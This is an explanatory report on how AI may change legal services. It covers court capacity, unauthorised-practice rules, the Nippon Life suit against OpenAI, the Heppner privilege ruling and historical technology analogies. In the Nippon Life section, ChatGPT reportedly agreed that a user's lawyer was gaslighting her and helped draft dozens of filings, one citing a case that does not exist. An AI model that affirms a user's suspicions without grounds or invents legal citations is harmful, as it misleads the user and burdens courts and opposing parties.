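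None of these figures isolates the effect of digital documents. The 74% rise in costs shrinks to about 40% after inflation, and a company's total also rises when it faces more big lawsuits, even if each costs the same. The trade association represents civil defence lawyers, whose clients would like less discovery. A document can also settle a case without appearing at a trial. Curl and colleagues say that the evidence is limited and that causal claims are difficult. They cite the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav, who thinks lawyers exaggerate the problem and wants courts to log discovery requests so that researchers can find out.

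The history shows that documents can become much easier to search without lawsuits becoming obviously cheaper. It is weaker evidence about AI that also reads and sorts the documents. Lawyers already use software that learns from a sample they have labelled and then classifies the rest. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, two of the scholars Curl and colleagues cite, hope this software will eventually cut the cost of discovery, but they don't assume it will.

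### Judges have to keep up

Cheaper filing should bring more disputes to court and more paper in each. Curl and colleagues cite a very rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by between two and five. Judges could take longer, hand cases to assistants or make it harder to sue, and all three would hurt people who had only just become able to afford a lawsuit. State courts have already responded in similar ways to debt claims. When it became cheaper for collectors to buy debts and sue over them, some courts delegated cases to assistants, and others ran "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence.

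Hiring more judges would help, but it is expensive. Arbel calculates that spending all of America's civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, on the $9.4 billion federal court system would raise its capacity by 30% at most. If the caseload doubled, about a third of each year's new cases would still join a backlog. Judges can also use AI. An early report from Brazil suggests that it is helping courts there close cases faster, although lawyers are also using it to file cases faster.

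Curl and colleagues object on legal, technical and moral grounds to letting software decide cases without a judge. They say that wanting humans involved is a value judgment rather than an empirical claim. Someone who would let software decide a dispute over a $200 deposit will see the need for human judges as a much less serious bottleneck, and it hardly affects two people who settle by email. Contracts are a mixed case, since a company buying a competitor will want to understand what it signs, but most people already accept privacy policies without reading them.

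### Upsolve and the difference between a pamphlet and advice

Regulation is the easiest of the three bottlenecks to test now, because courts are deciding who may give legal advice. Upsolve's case shows how UPL rules apply to an organisation that offers legal help openly. The non-profit's volunteers, called Justice Advocates, would ask people facing debt claims simple questions, advise them on whether to respond and which boxes to tick on the form, and explain how to file it. They would work from a guide that outside experts had reviewed and sign a promise to stay within it.

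People sued for debt in New York could use the volunteers' help. Between 70% and 90% of defendants in these suits never respond, and many of the claims are "clearly meritless", according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Both sides agreed that the volunteers would be breaking the rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), so the court had to decide whether the First Amendment protected them anyway.

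A district judge thought it probably did and barred New York from enforcing the rules against them. In September 2025 the Second Circuit agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that they do so regardless of its content. The rules therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which requires them to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. On March 6, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test and ruled for the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. Upsolve has appealed, and *Upsolve v. James* (Berry and Greenberg, 2026) describes a brief that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has filed in Upsolve's support.

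Kaplan accepted that New York could have chosen lighter training requirements, but said the choice belonged to the legislature. He also stressed that the rules forbid only advice to a specific person about that person's own case, so Upsolve may post its whole guide online, including when to tick each box.

A chatbot that used the guide would be hard to classify. Anyone can open the chatbot, as they can a pamphlet, but it applies the guide to one person's dates and debts, as a volunteer would. Kaplan's reason for the rule was that people are most likely to rely on bad advice when it concerns their own case, and this seems to apply to chatbots too. Curl and colleagues report that New York's state bar association thinks chatbots now "hover on the line" of unauthorised practice. Some legal researchers disagree, arguing either that software isn't a person who can exercise legal judgement or that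 it only provides information, as a court's paper guides do.

This uncertainty may deter a cautious organisation. LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits over the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) for years. A charity offering the public a debt-defence chatbot would be easy to identify and might have little money to defend itself. Yet someone sued over a debt can put the same question to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a legal service. The rules therefore most discourage the organisations that specialise in legal help and would take the most care over it.

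### The suit against OpenAI

Nippon Life (2026), the American arm of a Japanese insurer, is testing whether general chatbots are exempt. It sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, over the disability case that Graciela Dela Torre had settled in January 2024. A year after the settlement, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. According to Nippon Life, she gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and its answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied about three weeks later.

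According to Nippon Life, she made 30 more filings in the closed case and nearly 60 in a second lawsuit, and used ChatGPT to help draft all of them. One cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that doesn't exist. If this account is right, the filings cost her little, but Nippon Life had to pay lawyers to deal with them. The court still upheld the settlement.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. The company argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to the filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also called ChatGPT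 a research aid that improves access to justice. It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments.

OpenAI presents ChatGPT both as a valuable legal helper and as a program that merely predicts words, and these claims look hard to reconcile in Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. People may represent themselves, but that exemption doesn't cover whoever advises them. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes.

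The court had not ruled on Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI by early October, and its decision may settle less than either side hopes. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit OpenAI well, but Nippon Life relied on an older law about unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT isn't a person, another plaintiff could still try the 1917 law. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* instead treats the case as one about a badly designed product, in which the invented citation matters less than the lack of a firm barrier between legal information and legal practice.

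Nippon Life also points out that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025, to prohibit using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The change may help OpenAI in court, but it binds users and doesn't necessarily change how the model answers. Escher and colleagues tested models released up to 2026 and found that the newer ones did more of the work that courts reserve for lawyers. When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. The bill might not cover a chatbot that says it isn't a lawyer and then tells a tenant what to do.

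### Whether an opponent can read the chats

People usually speak freely to their lawyers because attorney-client privilege prevents the other side from demanding to know what they said. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided whether privilege covers chats with a public chatbot, apparently the first such ruling in the country. The case involved Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, without his lawyers suggesting it. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

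In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. He reasoned that Heppner had not been communicating with a lawyer, because Claude isn't one. The chats weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff thought it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Sending his lawyers the documents afterwards could not make the chats privileged.

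Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Rakoff rejected the argument because Heppner had acted on his own. He acknowledged that another judge in the same court had read the doctrine more broadly in 2021, but disagreed with her. Other courts may also apply the doctrine differently. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from a bar association in northern New York, contrasts *Heppner* with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which came out a week earlier. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v. Heppner*, the *Warner* ruling protected work that a litigant had prepared with AI.

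Rakoff also wrote that Heppner gave up privilege over anything his lawyers had told him once he typed it into Claude. On this reasoning, an American who uses a chatbot to check a lawyer's advice, or to put a lawyer's letter into plain English, could lose the right to keep it from the other side.

The woman in New York probably has little to fear, since few debt buyers would pay a lawyer to get her chats in a $3,000 case. A parent in a custody dispute, or a worker suing a former employer, faces an opponent with more reason to ask for theirs. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. Someone whose lawyer suggested using a chatbot might therefore be able to keep their chats private, while someone without a lawyer might have to turn over the same chats to the other side. That would give law firms an advantage unrelated to the quality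 of their AI.

### How courts treat AI-drafted filings

Courts are stricter with lawyers who file invented cases than with people who represent themselves. A California lawyer relied on fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. A federal judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

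Curl and colleagues list stricter rules suggested by Arbel, which include requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, or banning AI from the courtroom and punishing violations. They warn that such restrictions would reduce the flood of filings at the expense of poorer litigants. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented people's filings. Detection software makes mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, a ban would affect that share of their filings and be very hard to enforce.

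Bar associations have concentrated on lawyers. A New York City Bar committee wants national rules on AI in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct and says AI can't replace a lawyer's professional judgement, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Because the Model Rules govern lawyers, this change would bring more order to law firms' use of AI but wouldn't help a tenant who uses a chatbot without a lawyer.

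### Where the rules have loosened

Curl and colleagues complain that UPL rules are vague and vary from state to state, which keeps out competitors, including good ones, but they don't want to abolish regulation. Arizona and Utah have experimented most with looser rules. Both states loosened their ownership rules, and Utah also created a "sandbox" in which approved providers can get waivers from UPL rules while a state office monitors them.

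Between 2022 and 2025 the number of approved providers grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah. Lawyers and business groups had asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the reforms. Arizona's court refused, but Utah's raised its eligibility requirements. Bibas, a federal appeals judge, writes in a Yale Law Journal essay that lawyers might object because it is hard to offer cheap help to people who can't afford a lawyer without also attracting people who barely can, and small practices depend on fees from the second group.

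Utah's regulator received only twenty complaints. That suggests the new providers did no widespread, obvious harm, but the total isn't a rate, and people who get bad legal advice often don't realise it. The growth in Arizona is also a weak sign of better access, since a count of licences doesn't show who the providers serve or what they charge. Some critics worry that private equity firms and the financing of mass lawsuits are behind part of that growth. Investors seeking large payouts will probably prefer thousands of injury claims against a drug company to a tenant's claim for a deposit.

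Other states are changing who may give legal advice rather than who may own a firm. Seven have created a new type of licensed provider ranked below lawyers, and ten more are considering one. Bibas and the economist David Autor both compare these providers to nurse practitioners, who do some of the work that only doctors used to do. Someone with such a licence and a good AI tool might help the woman in New York for far less than a lawyer would charge.

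England and Wales loosened their rules much earlier. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed outside companies to own law firms and reserved only certain activities for authorised lawyers, such as conducting litigation but not giving ordinary legal advice. So British charity workers who advise people on debts don't face Upsolve's problem, and an AI-native firm such as Garfield can get a licence without a special sandbox. But Garfield opened almost two decades after the Act, and many of the British people JUSTICE surveyed still took everyday disputes to a chatbot.

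The English experience suggests that freer rules let new providers in but do not create a cheap service that anyone wants to run. AI may now make such a service possible. Regulators can also fail. In 2024 the Legal Services Board, which the Act set up to supervise the bodies that regulate lawyers, criticised the Solicitors Regulation Authority for not acting effectively before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in October 2023.

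Changing who may practise law wouldn't stop escalation or give judges more time. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges limit escalation by appointing neutral experts, paid by both parties, in place of rival ones. Judges could also use "special masters", outsiders who manage the exchange of documents before disputes arise. People could choose arbitration by AI, which would relieve the courts and could give a debtor a quick decision instead of a wait of years for a hearing. Arbitration might not stay voluntary, because companies already make it compulsory in contracts that customers cannot negotiate.

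### Advice the rules don't stop, and work without an opponent

The best reply to Curl and colleagues is that people already get legal advice from chatbots, whatever the UPL rules say. More than half of the legal conversations in the WildChat sample mainly sought advice on the user's own rights and options, and they took place without a licence, a sandbox or a change in the law. Regulation has had more effect on who supplies the AI than on whether the public uses it. Upsolve's volunteers can't give advice, while a general chatbot with no special training in New York debt law can. This supports the case for reform but weakens the prediction that little will change without it.

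A great deal of legal work also has no opponent. When someone writes a will, gives a relative a power of attorney or wants to understand a lease, no rival lawyer will respond by doing twice as much work. Curl and colleagues accept this for estate planning. They also accept that AI could make small practices cheaper by taking over non-legal work, such as finding clients and collecting payments.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carried the essay, described a friend who twice needed a lawyer for similar matters. The first time, the friend paid for a good many hours spent explaining the situation. The second time, the friend worked through it with a chatbot, had it draft the document and paid a lawyer only to check it, for a fraction of the earlier bill. The newsletter's reply called this a great use of AI and said the essay didn't mean that AI would never make legal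 services cheaper. This is one anecdote, but the saving is easy to explain, since the client bought fewer hours and nobody on the other side had a reason to add any.

Immigration is the most common legal topic in WildChat. An immigration applicant has no opponent who can respond by filing more, as in a lawsuit, but unlike someone writing a will, the applicant needs an official's decision. If chatbots help many more people apply, each application may cost less but take longer to decide.

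Debt claims could go the same way. At the 2013 level of about 4 million suits a year and a default rate of 70%, about 2.8 million defendants a year never respond. If chatbots persuaded half of them to answer, state courts would have 1.4 million more contested cases, more than doubling the present number. Many of these suits depend on nobody asking for proof, so some collectors would probably drop their weaker claims rather than pay to prove them. If they didn't, courts would need far more judges, or defendants would wait a long time for a hearing.

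## How earlier technologies changed other industries

How far courts and regulators hold AI back depends partly on how long institutions take to adjust, and history offers some evidence on that. People who forecast AI's future in law already use history, though loosely. Thompson compares AI to the mainframe, and Karpathy thinks chatbots have reversed the order in which technologies usually spread. Forecasters can find an earlier technology to match almost any forecast, so a comparison is more useful when it comes with a rule for predicting what should happen, because a case can then contradict the rule.

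### What counts as disruption

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, proposed the best-known rule of this kind, the theory of disruptive innovation, in 1995. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complained that people used the word "disruption" for any upheaval in which successful companies stumble. The paper uses it for a narrower process. An established company keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers, because they pay the most. Eventually the product does more than some buyers need, while other people still can't afford it. A smaller company starts with one of these groups and sells it a simpler or cheaper product that the established company's main customers consider inferior. The established company barely responds, because the newcomer's customers offer little profit. The newcomer then improves its product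 until the main customers find it good enough and switch.

A newcomer gains what Christensen calls a low-end foothold by selling to buyers who will accept a lesser product at a lower price, as small steel mills and discount stores did. It gains a new-market foothold by selling to people who had bought nothing before. Xerox, for example, made expensive photocopiers for large corporations, so school librarians and people who ran bowling leagues made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling them small personal copiers and gradually won a large place in Xerox's main market too.

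The definition excludes Uber. Uber started in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and its first customers were mostly people who already took taxis and didn't think Uber was worse. Christensen and colleagues call this a sustaining innovation, one that gives existing customers a better product. They expect newcomers of this kind to lose because established companies fight hard for their best customers, and in the disk-drive industry only 6% of such newcomers succeeded. They treat Uber as an exception and attribute its success largely to regulation, which controlled entry and prices in many cities and left taxi companies with little habit of innovating. Rules also protect lawyers from newcomers, so Uber may be as useful a comparison for law as the copier.

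By these definitions, Harvey is a sustaining innovation because it helps established firms serve the clients they already have. Carta Law has a low-end foothold if its chief executive is right that private equity firms overpay top law firms for routine work. A free chatbot has a new-market foothold when its user would otherwise have gone without legal help.

Christensen's theory predicts that established law firms will neglect these customers, the cheap services will improve, and clients who now pay established firms will begin to switch. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. Large firms are neglecting people with $3,000 debts, but it is much less clear that they are neglecting routine contracts, since Cooley has already bought a stake in Crosby. As for switching, the new firms' share of the market is still tiny.

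A single failure wouldn't refute the theory, because Christensen and colleagues accept that some disruptive innovations fail. Testing it takes many cases.

### Seven cases out of 77

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh ran such a test in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They checked whether 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples in two books each had four features that the books describe. For each case, they questioned at least one expert, such as a historian of the industry, and didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation.

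| Feature of a disruption | Cases that lacked it |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their product | 24 of 77 (31%) |
| The product had outrun what customers needed | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Established companies were able to respond | 30 of 77 (39%) |
| Established companies floundered as a result | 29 of 77 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks fitted well.

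The idea that products outrun their customers' needs fits these cases worst. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because hand drawing cost too much, not because it was better than audiences needed. When asked whether surgery had gone beyond what patients needed, a doctor who knew the business of health care asked if that would mean "too little risk of death?" Lawsuits are similar, since no defendant wants a worse chance of keeping their home. The idea fits routine corporate work better, since a company that signs hundreds of similar supply contracts may well be paying for more care than most of them need.

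Legal education is one of the 77 cases. Christensen thought law schools had responded weakly to online legal training, but the American Bar Association limited how many hours of online courses an accredited school could offer. Physical and online law schools have gone on serving different students. Rule 5.4 similarly restricts how American law firms can respond when a rival with outside investors undercuts them.

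One weakness of the test is that each verdict rests on the opinion of one or a few experts, though King and Baatartogtokh reasonably reply that a few random mistakes wouldn't change the overall result. A more serious weakness is that they asked about all four features, including overshooting, in every case. Christensen and colleagues use overshooting to explain low-end footholds, but a newcomer who sells to people who had bought nothing doesn't obviously need it. Some of the 60 cases may therefore still count as new-market disruptions. This matters for chatbots because their best claim to being disruptive is as a new-market disruption.

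Christensen's forecasts are harder to defend. In 2003 he and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging, but X-ray tomography and then MRI improved so fast that ultrasound kept only specialised uses, such as prenatal care. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that managers should treat the theory as a warning about what they may overlook, not as a forecast.

They also found a simpler explanation for at least 30% of the cases. A new opportunity attracted so many newcomers that a few were bound to choose better business models than the handful of established companies did. Most internet start-ups failed, for example, but there were thousands of them. If hundreds of AI-native law firms open, one of them could become very large even if most fail and the old firms make no particular mistake.

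### Electric motors in factories

Factory owners took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change through the engineering journals and society meetings of the time. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole plant.

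Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Others removed the shafts entirely and put a motor on every machine. Engineers called this arrangement unit drive, and it did not become the most common one until the 1920s.

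| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the decade after, although electric motors already supplied half the power in 1919. Devine attributes the large gains to rearranging the factory. Cheaper power mattered little, because the fuel used to generate electricity was only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. Cutting coal use by a quarter, a typical saving, therefore lowered total costs by less than 1%.

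With a motor on each machine, factory owners could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could move parts where the belts had been, lighting improved, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same workers, machines and floor space. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

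These gains took so long partly because few owners were willing to scrap equipment that still worked. Electricity companies found it easier to sell to people who were building new factories. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, most of which they had built to be driven by belts. A Maine shoe factory was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

Devine's figures can't show how much of the jump after 1919 came from motors, since other things also changed in those years. But the Stanford economic historian Paul David, who had compared the electric motor with the computer in a well-known 1990 article, draws the same lesson in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy pays off only after people develop many other things to go with it, including buildings,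 skills, kinds of organisation and regulations. That usually takes decades, and he stresses that success isn't guaranteed, because people spend part of the time on ideas that lead nowhere.

Owners made nearly all of these decisions, so electrification was mostly top-down. The exception was at the edge of the market, where many small manufacturers couldn't afford a power plant and rented space in large buildings powered by the landlord's shaft. Electricity companies gave them a supply of their own for the first time, and from 1905 Detroit Edison lent its customers motors and installed them free. Small manufacturers were a major source of new demand in some places, but they needed a supplier to do the engineering for them.

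### Personal computers and the mainframe

During the 1980s, personal computers spread among office staff while a central department continued to run the mainframe that handled payroll, accounts and reservations. People who had waited weeks for that department to produce a sales report could now build a spreadsheet themselves. Staff probably often brought in the machines without asking the department, as is commonly claimed, but the best data on the period come from surveys of the department's own managers, who were poorly placed to know.

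Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, used those surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of the country's large-scale computing users. They found that until the late 1980s, small machines took over little of the mainframes' work. Staff used the small machines for new tasks, and existing mainframe users stayed with their systems.

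Once companies could network desktop computers with shared servers, the combination could do a mainframe's work and was easier to use. Mainframe makers' sales and profits fell dramatically, and IBM lost its lead in large business systems. Technology writers predicted that the mainframe would soon disappear.

By 1994, between 42% and 60% of the sites had begun to install servers, depending on what counts as a server. Only 1,857, or 15%, had got rid of their last mainframe, though about another fifth had dropped out of the surveys and some of those may have switched. Total mainframe capacity was still growing, but more slowly than before.

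Bresnahan and Greenstein compared several explanations for the delay. One was that computing departments were protecting their jobs. Among sites with complex systems, those that had written more of their own software started later but took no longer to finish. Determined resistance would have delayed the finish too. Another explanation was that IBM and its rivals had locked customers in. Customers with close ties to one maker also started later, but the ties didn't stop them from finishing.

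The best explanation was what Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention, the work users have to do themselves before a new technology is useful to them. To move its accounts to a new kind of computer, a bank had to rewrite its programs, change people's jobs and work out new procedures, and a mistake could stop the business. Many companies paid to run both systems until they trusted the new one. Engineers who mainly needed fast calculations switched first, while banks, insurers and state governments switched last, although they had the most to gain in the long run.

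This study measured when companies switched, not what they earned from it, so it gives only indirect evidence about profits, but the national figures are consistent with a long delay. According to David, American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, and it didn't speed up again until about 1997. In 2000, David thought it was still too early to know whether computers had caused the speedup.

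### Typefaces, cartoons and film

Some established companies survive a change of technology even when newcomers build better machines. Economists attribute this to complementary assets, the things besides the technology that a company needs to make money from it. A brand, a sales force or a stock of content can keep its value even when the machinery becomes obsolete.

*Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) is a history of the companies that made typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing. The industry moved from casting letters in hot metal to photographing them, and later to digital machines and lasers. Each change required new engineering skills, yet some established manufacturers survived several of them. Linotype, whose hot-metal machine dates from 1886, owned a library of typefaces. Newspapers and printers wanted to keep the same typefaces when they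 changed machines, so a rival with a better machine still had to offer typefaces they would accept.

King and Baatartogtokh describe a similar case in animation. Disney had no special advantage in making films by computer, but it was very good at marketing, distribution and theme parks. It worked with Pixar, the leading computer-animation studio, and later bought it.

Complementary assets don't always save the original business. Kodak and Fujifilm both lost the market for photographic film to digital cameras. King and Baatartogtokh report that Fujifilm barely covered its costs on digital cameras, which many people credit for its survival. It prospered instead by using its knowledge of chemistry to make coatings and cosmetics. The management scholar Willy Shih, whom they quote, warns that a company may keep a valuable brand through a change like this and still find that competition has destroyed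 the profits in its market.

### Three conditions that decide the outcome

These histories differ in who moved first, but the same conditions explain much of what happened next.

| | Factory motors | Personal computers | Typesetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to adopt | Owners | Staff outside the computing department | Printers and newspapers |
| People who had gone without | A few, mainly small manufacturers | Many | Few |
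| What happened to established firms' other assets | Old buildings and shafts became a burden | Old programs kept mainframes in use for a while | Typefaces kept their value |
| Reorganisation | Essential, and took about 40 years | Essential, and still unfinished in 1994 | Less important |

#### Whether the tool serves people who went without

People without lawyers fit this condition well. Low-income Americans get no help, or too little, for most of their civil legal problems, and a chatbot costs them nothing. When personal computers were new, office staff did many new things with them, and mainframe customers hardly noticed. In the same way, chatbots could help millions of tenants and debtors for years without taking much revenue from a large firm like Kirkland or even from a small family-law practice.

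In the next step of Christensen's account, paying customers switch to the cheap product when they can see that it has become good enough. That step is doubtful in law. An office manager could judge a photocopy by looking at it, but legal help is a credence good, so a client may not be able to tell when a chatbot's advice has become as good as a lawyer's, and could switch too early as easily as too late.

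Many chatbot users had not gone without help. Almost all of those in the British survey also had other sources of help, so they are more like Uber's first passengers than the librarians with carbon paper.

The theory also assumes that established companies neglect the newcomer's cheap technology. In Christensen's histories, newcomers improve their products to escape competition from other cheap suppliers, and so enter the established companies' market. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need legal fees, and they already sell to both law firms and the public. When a chatbot gets better at housing law, housing lawyers can soon use the same improvement.

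Chatbots can now only begin a legal job. Something like the network that joined desktop computers to servers could still let them finish it, perhaps a link to the court's filing system or a lawyer who checks their work for a small fixed fee. Garfield, the English debt-recovery firm, comes close to this for small claims.

#### Whether established firms' other assets keep their value

Large law firms have several assets like Linotype's typefaces. Roberts and Wilkins mention the formal opinion letters of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, which carry more weight than any alternative provider's could. An AI system can write such a letter, but the other side in a deal wants one signed by the firm. Reputation should hold its value better in law than in most industries, because clients who can't judge the work have little else to rely on.

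A law firm's reputation protects some of its work far more than the rest. A board facing a hostile takeover will pay for Sullivan & Cromwell's name, but clients don't need it for a routine sales contract.

The comparison with typesetting fits law badly in two ways. First, Linotype owned its typefaces, but a law firm's most valuable relationships belong largely to its partners, who can leave. Weil's partners voted to dissolve the firm in November 2026, and its biggest earners went to other established firms. Such moves are good for established firms as a group but not for any one of them. Second, the value of a licence to practise depends on rules that a court or legislature can change. The licence is probably the main protection that small practices have, because few of them have a famous name.

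An established firm that adapts early may still lose its dominance. Roberts and Wilkins compare Kirkland with IBM, which set up its personal-computer division in Boca Raton, Florida, far from the mainframe managers who might have killed it. They present IBM as willing to disrupt itself, unlike its rivals Wang and Digital Equipment Corporation. But according to Bresnahan and Greenstein, IBM lost its dominance in large systems in the early 1990s. If the comparison holds, Kirkland could build excellent AI and still lose the work that pays for it.

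New competitors may also end up copying established ones, as happened among American universities. Christensen and colleagues write that new kinds of college kept opening for people whom the old ones had excluded, then spent heavily on research, dormitories and sports to look more like the elite. Their costs rose, and with few exceptions the top 20 universities stayed the top 20. Norm Law may be tempted to do the same. If it keeps hiring star partners, it will need to charge enough to pay them. In that case established firms would keep their position and clients wouldn't get much cheaper help.

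#### Whether people must reorganise the work

A law firm that gives its associates a chatbot but changes nothing else is roughly like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts. The associates draft faster, but a partner still reviews everything in the same order and the client still pays by the hour. Firms like Covenant are closer to the new factories, because they built their reviews around the software and had no old system to replace.

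Law firms also do the work twice when an associate rereads the contracts to check the AI's memo, as the computing departments did when they ran old and new systems at once during testing. They see savings only when they trust the tool enough to stop rechecking.

Electrification is a poor guide to how much AI could save in legal services. Fuel was a tiny part of a factory's costs, so cheaper power alone could not have saved much. Lawyers' time is most of what a client pays for, and AI reduces it directly. A firm willing to pass on the saving could therefore cut a fixed fee substantially without reorganizing.

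Lawsuits are also harder to rearrange than factories. A factory owner could move every machine in the building, but a law firm controls only its own part of a case. The opponent, the judge and the court clerk each have their own procedures, and redesigning a lawsuit would require all of them to change. David counts new regulations among the things that people have to develop before a technology pays off. On that view, the rules on unauthorised practice and the shortage of judges are part of the ordinary delay, although factory owners didn't need a legislature's permission to rearrange their machines.

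People without lawyers have very little of their own to reorganise, though the woman in New York sued over a forgotten credit card still needs a court that will read the answer she files.

If AI follows the pattern of electrification and the personal computer, surveys should keep showing high use of AI in law firms and little change in prices, and cheaper help should come first from new providers or from lawyers who have redesigned their work. The evidence so far fits this forecast, since most small firms in Clio's survey use AI and haven't changed their pricing. The forecast would be wrong if fees fell sharply at ordinary firms that had bought AI software and changed nothing else.

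### Famous cases and a fast technology

Historians and economists study electric motors and personal computers because both changed the world. Few people write about technologies that looked equally promising and came to nothing, so the famous cases make large changes look more likely than they are. They may also make delay look like a sign of eventual success, when a technology can spread slowly because it isn't very useful. Christensen also built his theory on an unusual case, the disk drive industry, which he wrote had changed more quickly and thoroughly than any other.

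The typical delay may also be shorter this time. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by 1900, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an article about David's work in the newsletter Faster, Please!. About half of American adults were using chatbots less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. They could use the phones and internet connections they already had, whereas electric lighting required wiring each house.

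Christensen and colleagues think the pace of a disruption depends on how quickly the underlying technology improves. Steelmaking improved slowly, and Nucor, which ran small mills, needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steelmakers, while Compaq caught up with Digital Equipment Corporation in 12 years because computers improved faster. AI is improving faster than either technology did, judging by how quickly scores on Harvey's benchmark have risen.

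Faster improvement in a technology doesn't by itself speed up the other changes needed to use it. Motors were good enough for unit drive long before most factories used it, and in the 1990s servers were on sale for years before banks were willing to rely on them. Unlike motors, AI may help with those other changes, because it can rewrite a court form in plain English, convert an old program or draft a new procedure for a firm to try. But the partners, judges and legislators who would have to approve the changes still decide at their own speed.

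## How earlier technologies changed legal services

Both law firms and people without lawyers have adopted new technologies before. Firms began paying for computerised research in the 1970s, while people without lawyers bought self-help books and, later, legal documents online. Those products did much less than today's AI, but hourly billing and the rules on who may practise law affected them too.

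### Searching case law by computer

American lawyers argue from earlier court decisions, so they spend a lot of time looking for them. Until the 1970s they used printed indexes that sorted cases by topic. Lexis went on sale in 1973 and at first covered mainly Ohio and New York. It let a lawyer type in words and retrieve every decision that contained them. West Publishing, which printed the standard case reports, followed with Westlaw in 1975.

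Law firms connected to online research services by telephone and paid for the time they spent searching. Many billed clients separately for this. In 1993 the American Bar Association told lawyers not to charge more for such services than they cost the firm, unless the client had agreed. The suppliers later moved towards flat fees, which are hard to divide between clients, and many corporate clients refused to pay for research separately. Firms then treated the charges as overhead and recovered them through their hourly rates.

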